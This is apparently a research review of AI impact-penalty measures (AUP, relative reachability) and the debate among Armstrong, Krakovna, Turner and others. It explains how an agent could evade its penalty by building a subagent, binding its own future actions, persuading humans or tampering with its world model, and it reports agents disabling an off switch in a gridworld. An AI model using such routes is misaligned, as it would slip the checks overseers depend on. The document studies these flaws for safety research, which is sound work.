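Attainable utility is calculated as if the agent started pursuing the auxiliary goal now, which it never will. The subagent can therefore follow one rule if the agent switches goals and another if it doesn't. In Armstrong's summary of the series, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the subagent does nothing for two turns and then whatever it likes. If the first agent wanted the red button, it would set off during those two turns, before the subagent could interfere. It stays put instead, and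 the subagent can act freely from the third turn.

A more general version works for any list of auxiliary goals. The subagent watches the first agent's next move and dismantles itself if the first agent starts to pursue one of them. The first agent then has the same prospects as if it had never built anything, so for every auxiliary goal i

Qᵢ(s, build the subagent) = Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and each term of the AUP penalty is zero. A longer list of goals doesn't help much, because the first agent can switch to only one goal at a time, and the subagent has to respond only to that one. If it can't dismantle itself, it can help or hinder the first agent by just enough to restore the original value.

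One commenter suspected that this was circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for the auxiliary goal, which in turn depends on how the subagent will behave. Armstrong answered that the subagent doesn't need to work this out. The first agent can build it to get out of the way if the first agent starts moving, and walking to the red button is then clearly the best way to reach it.

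### Measures of the agent and measures of the world

The trick works because attainable utility is defined in terms of one particular agent. Armstrong calls such measures indexical. Relative reachability is also indexical, since it depends on which states the agent can reach. But the coarse-feature measure depends only on the world. For example, air pressure in Dhaka is the same quantity whoever changes it.

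The obvious fix, adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty, requires the designer to first define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the second robot could be brainless and just go straight. It could even be a boulder that the agent has set rolling. Calculating what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south makes no sense, and a robot with a fixed program is equally unable to turn.

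*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in Armstrong's series, shows that even a world-referring measure fails under the stepwise baseline without rollouts. Once its subagent is working, the agent itself does nothing on every turn, so in a deterministic world the actual state and the baseline state are identical. The distance between them is therefore zero, whether the designer measures it in reachable states, attainable utility or air pressure. Only building the subagent can incur a penalty.

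### What survives under the inaction baseline

The inaction baseline goes back to the start of the episode, so the subagent's work doesn't change it. A world-referring measure then counts everything the subagent changes, as if the agent had done it. For self-referring measures, the result depends on the summary function.

Some measures penalise only gains in ability. In Armstrong's second gridworld, the agent starts eight turns from a red button, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on that button. The attainable utility of this goal at the start is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ = 0.9. A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns but passes right by the red one, where the attainable utility would be 0.9. A winding corridor takes 28 turns but never brings the agent within eight turns of the red button. If the penalty on gains is heavy, the agent takes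 this longer route, and its discounted reward is γ²⁸, or about 0.05.

A subagent can use the short corridor. When it stands next to the red button, the first agent is still eight turns away, and the penalty is still zero. If building the subagent takes three turns, the discounted reward is γ¹², or 0.28. The plan is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

For this to work, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. If it could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the red button would be one turn away for the first agent too. The subagent must also never step on the red button. Otherwise the first agent could earn the auxiliary reward by waiting, and its attainable utility would climb towards 1 as the subagent came closer. The restriction is therefore on using a power rather than having it, so the subagent may learn to teleport as long as it doesn't teleport to the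 red button.

Penalties for losing ability hold up better. Suppose the agent is 15 turns from the red button and the only legs available for the subagent are its own. If it gives them away, its attainable utility drops from γ¹⁵, about 0.21, to zero, and it incurs the penalty. It can avoid this by building a subagent that obeys orders, since it can then still have the red button pressed, but in that case it hasn't lost any ability. Armstrong's results for the main combinations are:

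| What the measure penalises | Can a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in features of the world | yes | no |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | yes | no |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | yes | mostly |

When the measure counts both gains and losses, as AUP does, the agent must satisfy both conditions at once. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but also a bank card, so that the amount stays low but you could always raise it. He concludes that subagents damage AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP was meant to keep the agent weak, while relative reachability was meant to keep its options open. Formally, the difference is in the summary function, not in whether the values come from states or from reward functions.

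That is only a limited success for reachability. Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful enough agent can do great damage and still reach every state it could reach before, because it has many more actions available. For example, an agent that could rebuild a city would lose no reachability by destroying it.

### Krakovna's reply

Krakovna objected that nobody should expect the stepwise baseline to catch subagents, or any other delayed effect, without inaction rollouts. With rollouts, the subagent's actions appear in the simulated future where the agent builds the subagent, but not in the simulated future used for comparison. In her view, the agent escapes a penalty only if the subagent never achieves any of the auxiliary goals, and the designer can choose goals that the subagent is certain to achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

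Armstrong accepted part of this in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, agreeing that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. The results for the inaction baseline then apply, so the subagent can't press the red button but can still learn to teleport. But the rollouts have to simulate inaction. If they simulate some other policy, the subagent can protect the first agent's abilities for as long as the first agent follows that policy, then do as it pleases once the first agent's inaction shows that it isn't following the policy.

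He had two further objections. One was that Krakovna's auxiliary goal required a definition of a subagent. She replied that it required only a record of the earlier state, which seems right. His other objection is harder to answer. Any useful plan incurs some penalty, so the designer has to set the penalty's weight low enough to allow some plans. The subagent's plan only needs a lower penalty than the safe plans have, and an intelligent subagent can adjust the first agent's prospects much more finely than ordinary actions can.

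Krakovna gave another reason why delegation might lower an agent's penalty. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the driver at every bend for avoiding a crash. An agent that lets a subagent drive incurs the penalty only once, at the handover. She considers this a general fault of inaction rollouts that researchers need to fix.

### What the agent must be able to do

The argument relies on demanding assumptions. The agent must be able to build a subagent nearly as capable as itself, and it must write the subagent's program before assembling the body. This order matters because the agent could use a half-built subagent for the auxiliary goals if it were still reprogrammable, which would raise the agent's attainable utility. The subagent must be able to tell whether the agent has switched goals, and it may also have to compensate the agent for the materials it used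 up.

Armstrong constructed these plans by hand for small worlds and argues that a much more intelligent agent would find other such plans in larger worlds, since nobody has proved that it can't. He says this step is the most open to criticism. Another researcher, summarizing the argument, suggested that the penalty might be prohibitive if a simple subagent that serves a single auxiliary goal is much easier to build than a general one, because using the parts for the general one would then lower the attainable utility of every goal.

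Turner accepted that something important was wrong. He said the main open problem in impact measurement is that the agent can make the formal measure of its power diverge from its real power. He also noted that Armstrong had implicitly enlarged the set of actions by letting the robot write arbitrary programs into another machine. The gridworld and Game of Life tests in Turner's thesis were not designed to give an agent a second agent to program, so they are not evidence either way about subagents.

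Nobody appears to have shown a trained agent discovering the plan. In the 2020 discussions, Krakovna mentioned that Armstrong was working on subagent gridworlds, but no results seem to have followed.

### Binding its later self

The agent can evade the penalty without a subagent. Armstrong's general point is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can evade it "by adding restrictions to its own future actions". He compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens.

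Under a self-referring penalty, an agent that plans perfectly can gain by removing one of its own options. With an ordinary reward function it never gains this way, since it could always leave the option unused. Suppose the agent walks down the short corridor itself, and a timer on its legs prevents it from turning towards the red button until a delay has passed. When the agent is one square away from the red button, a delay of seven turns makes the button eight turns away, as it was at the start. The deviation is zero again, and the agent reaches the blue button in nine turns. It has given up only the option of going to the red button sooner, which it never meant to use.

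This is a form of time inconsistency. At each step, the formula calculates the penalty as if the agent will pursue an auxiliary goal from the next step on. When the next step comes, the agent continues with its task instead, and the formula repeats the false assumption for the following step. The agent can predict this, so it gains by limiting its future ability to pursue the auxiliary goal, even though it will never actually switch to that goal.

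Looking for subagents in the environment would therefore not be enough, because a timer, a locked door or a line of code could do the same job. Turner agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether some design might remove the incentive. A commenter suggested that the problem comes from treating the agent as separate from its environment. An agent that reprograms itself may become much more capable without changing the outside world, and a penalty on changes to the outside world would miss this. Turner found this plausible and became somewhat more inclined to think that there is no clean solution.

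### Getting people to do it

An agent that can't build a subagent may be able to persuade a human to act as one. Naiff and Goel mention this alternative and compare it to the problem of keeping an AI in a box when it can talk to its guards.

The agent can't program people to step aside in imaginary situations, as it can with robots, so its influence over them tends to show up in its own attainable utility. If a factory owner will do whatever the agent recommends, the agent could have the factory make almost anything, and AUP should count that as a large gain. But an agent that persuades somebody of one thing, once, gains much less lasting ability. A measure of its abilities may then hardly change, even though the person may go on to do something drastic.

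How a designer attributes the person's action matters more here than the choice of abilities or features. In his work on clinginess, Turner saw no way to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they decide to break it, without making a judgement about values. A commenter on the subagent posts raised the same difficulty. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on Carl's age, among many other things, and the AUP formula includes none of them. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring and that a good measure of power would make the question unnecessary. That may be true of an agent that takes over a country through its followers, but a measure of power doesn't help decide who is responsible for a broken vase.

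Krakovna thought that penalising the agent for human reactions might lead it to avoid undue influence on people. The inaction baseline penalises these reactions and the stepwise baseline without rollouts doesn't, so she saw a trade-off between preventing manipulation and preventing offsetting.

### The task reward as the only auxiliary goal

Turner's own remedy starts from the idea that an agent gathers power to do better at its own goal. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. The agent could build a machine that detects whether the agent is pursuing survival and, if so, cuts its chances of surviving back to their original level. It could then gain any amount of power over people without increasing its measured ability to survive, even though that ability looks like a good proxy for power.

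If the auxiliary goal is the task reward R itself, the agent can't become better at R without becoming better at the goal the penalty uses. Nor can it secretly do better at the penalised objective, because that objective is R minus something and so can never be worth more than R. After several revisions, Turner arrived at the penalty

λ · max( E[V(next state) | a] − E[V(next state) | ∅], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

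where V and Q are the attainable utilities of the task reward. The numerator counts only gains and leaves out reward that arrives immediately, so the agent may collect what is in front of it. The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step. It keeps the penalty from fading when the agent is already so powerful that nothing changes its prospects much.

In the off-switch gridworld, the agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas Model-free AUP did so at any λ up to 1. Turner reported testing this penalty only in this environment.

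Krakovna doubted that the formula could usefully moderate the agent. She expected it either to do nothing or simply to optimise its reward, depending on λ. A small calculation supports her view. If the robot is two moves from a goal with reward 1, and γ = 0.9, then V is 1 after one move towards the goal and 0.9 after waiting, so the numerator is 0.1. The denominator is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and the penalty is 1.11λ. In any deterministic world, an optimal step that brings no immediate reward incurs a penalty of λ/γ, provided that waiting brings no immediate reward either. With γ close to 1, a goal that takes ten such steps is worth pursuing only if λ is below about 0.1. The robot walks straight to the goal or not at all, and breaking a vase in its path adds nothing to the penalty if the vase has no bearing on the task.

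Krakovna's own example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. It is penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and kill everyone, because that doesn't. She concluded that the method can't prevent side effects even in principle. Turner answered that he was concerned with a superintelligent agent's drive for power, which he expected to be the main route to catastrophe. He added that random auxiliary goals fail against such an agent anyway. Krakovna wasn't convinced that catastrophes generally require taking over the world, since pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't.

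Rohin Shah questioned the underlying idea, which Turner had compared to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or find steel that produced fewer defects. He also couldn't say what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner later conceded that Shah and others had good arguments against these particular equations, though he still thought a better version might exist.

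An agent can also avoid the penalty by building a subagent. In private correspondence that Turner published, Armstrong described a subagent that takes N turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues R. If the agent finishes a turn late, the subagent pursues R at once. Building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward on every turn of construction, so the numerator is zero and the agent incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing.

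### Changing the model that computes the penalty

All these penalties depend on the agent's own predictions. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent therefore has a reason to change its world model so that it predicts a low impact. The problem resembles reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its reward signal instead of doing its task. They think the incentive is stronger here, because lowering the penalty this way gives the agent more freedom to pursue its goals in the real world, not just a better signal.

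The strength of the agent's incentive to deceive itself should depend on whether the penalty uses the same model as planning. If it does, false beliefs also spoil the agent's plans. A robot that convinced itself there were no walls would incur no penalty for damaging them, but it would keep bumping into them. It would gain only from errors that don't affect its task, such as the belief that nothing lives in the river downstream of its factory. If the penalty has a separate model, the agent can corrupt that model and keep the one it plans with intact.

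A designer could have the agent judge every future effect with its current model. The agent would then predict that a plan to forget about fish leads to dead fish, and the plan would incur the full penalty. But the agent would also keep judging with the current model's mistakes. Freezing the description of states has the same problem. This approach also wouldn't stop an agent from avoiding learning something inconvenient. Naiff and Goel found little research on world-model tampering in connection with low impact. They regret this because they consider the topic as important as the choice of baseline or deviation measure.

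### Whether to expect a measure that holds

Shah argued in general terms that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still leave the AI enough freedom to do something useful. One reply was to give up independence from human values, because a measure that needs some information about values is still worth having if it is easier to specify than the values themselves. Most researchers in the debate, including Krakovna, seem to have moved towards this position, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's subagent objection, which applies even when people have chosen the auxiliary goals carefully.

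Turner and Armstrong also drew opposite lessons from the same history. Turner recalled that critics had repeatedly announced a fatal flaw in AUP. Each flaw had turned out to be a design choice he could change, and he thought the subagent problem probably would too. Armstrong replied that people had repeatedly announced an impact measure that worked, and that he had always found a way to break it, so he expected this one to break too. Neither record settles much, but Armstrong's is slightly stronger evidence. A measure meant to restrain a superintelligent agent has to withstand every plan the agent can find, so a critic needs to find only one plan that defeats it. Armstrong did admit that he was surprised AUP's restriction on losing power had not failed as well.

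Even a perfect formula might not help much, for three reasons Turner gave in a 2019 discussion on LessWrong. Competition encourages developers to cut safety measures that slow them down. If people can build powerful AI but can't align it, the first developer who sets the penalty too low or removes it can undo everyone else's caution. And limiting each AI system's impact may not stop many systems from gradually pushing society off course together. Turner said he wasn't that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and he continued the work mostly because it clarified what power and impact are.

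These arguments all assume an agent that searches for actions that maximise its task reward minus the penalty. In a note he later added to his posts, Turner rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained system's goals. He now holds that reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the system during training. On that view, a network trained with an AUP penalty might acquire cautious habits and never look for a loophole. The subagent argument would still apply in full to a program that plans by computing the formula, as the planning agents in Turner's gridworlds did. Whether it applies to a trained network is an empirical question, and testing it would require an environment that contains spare parts.
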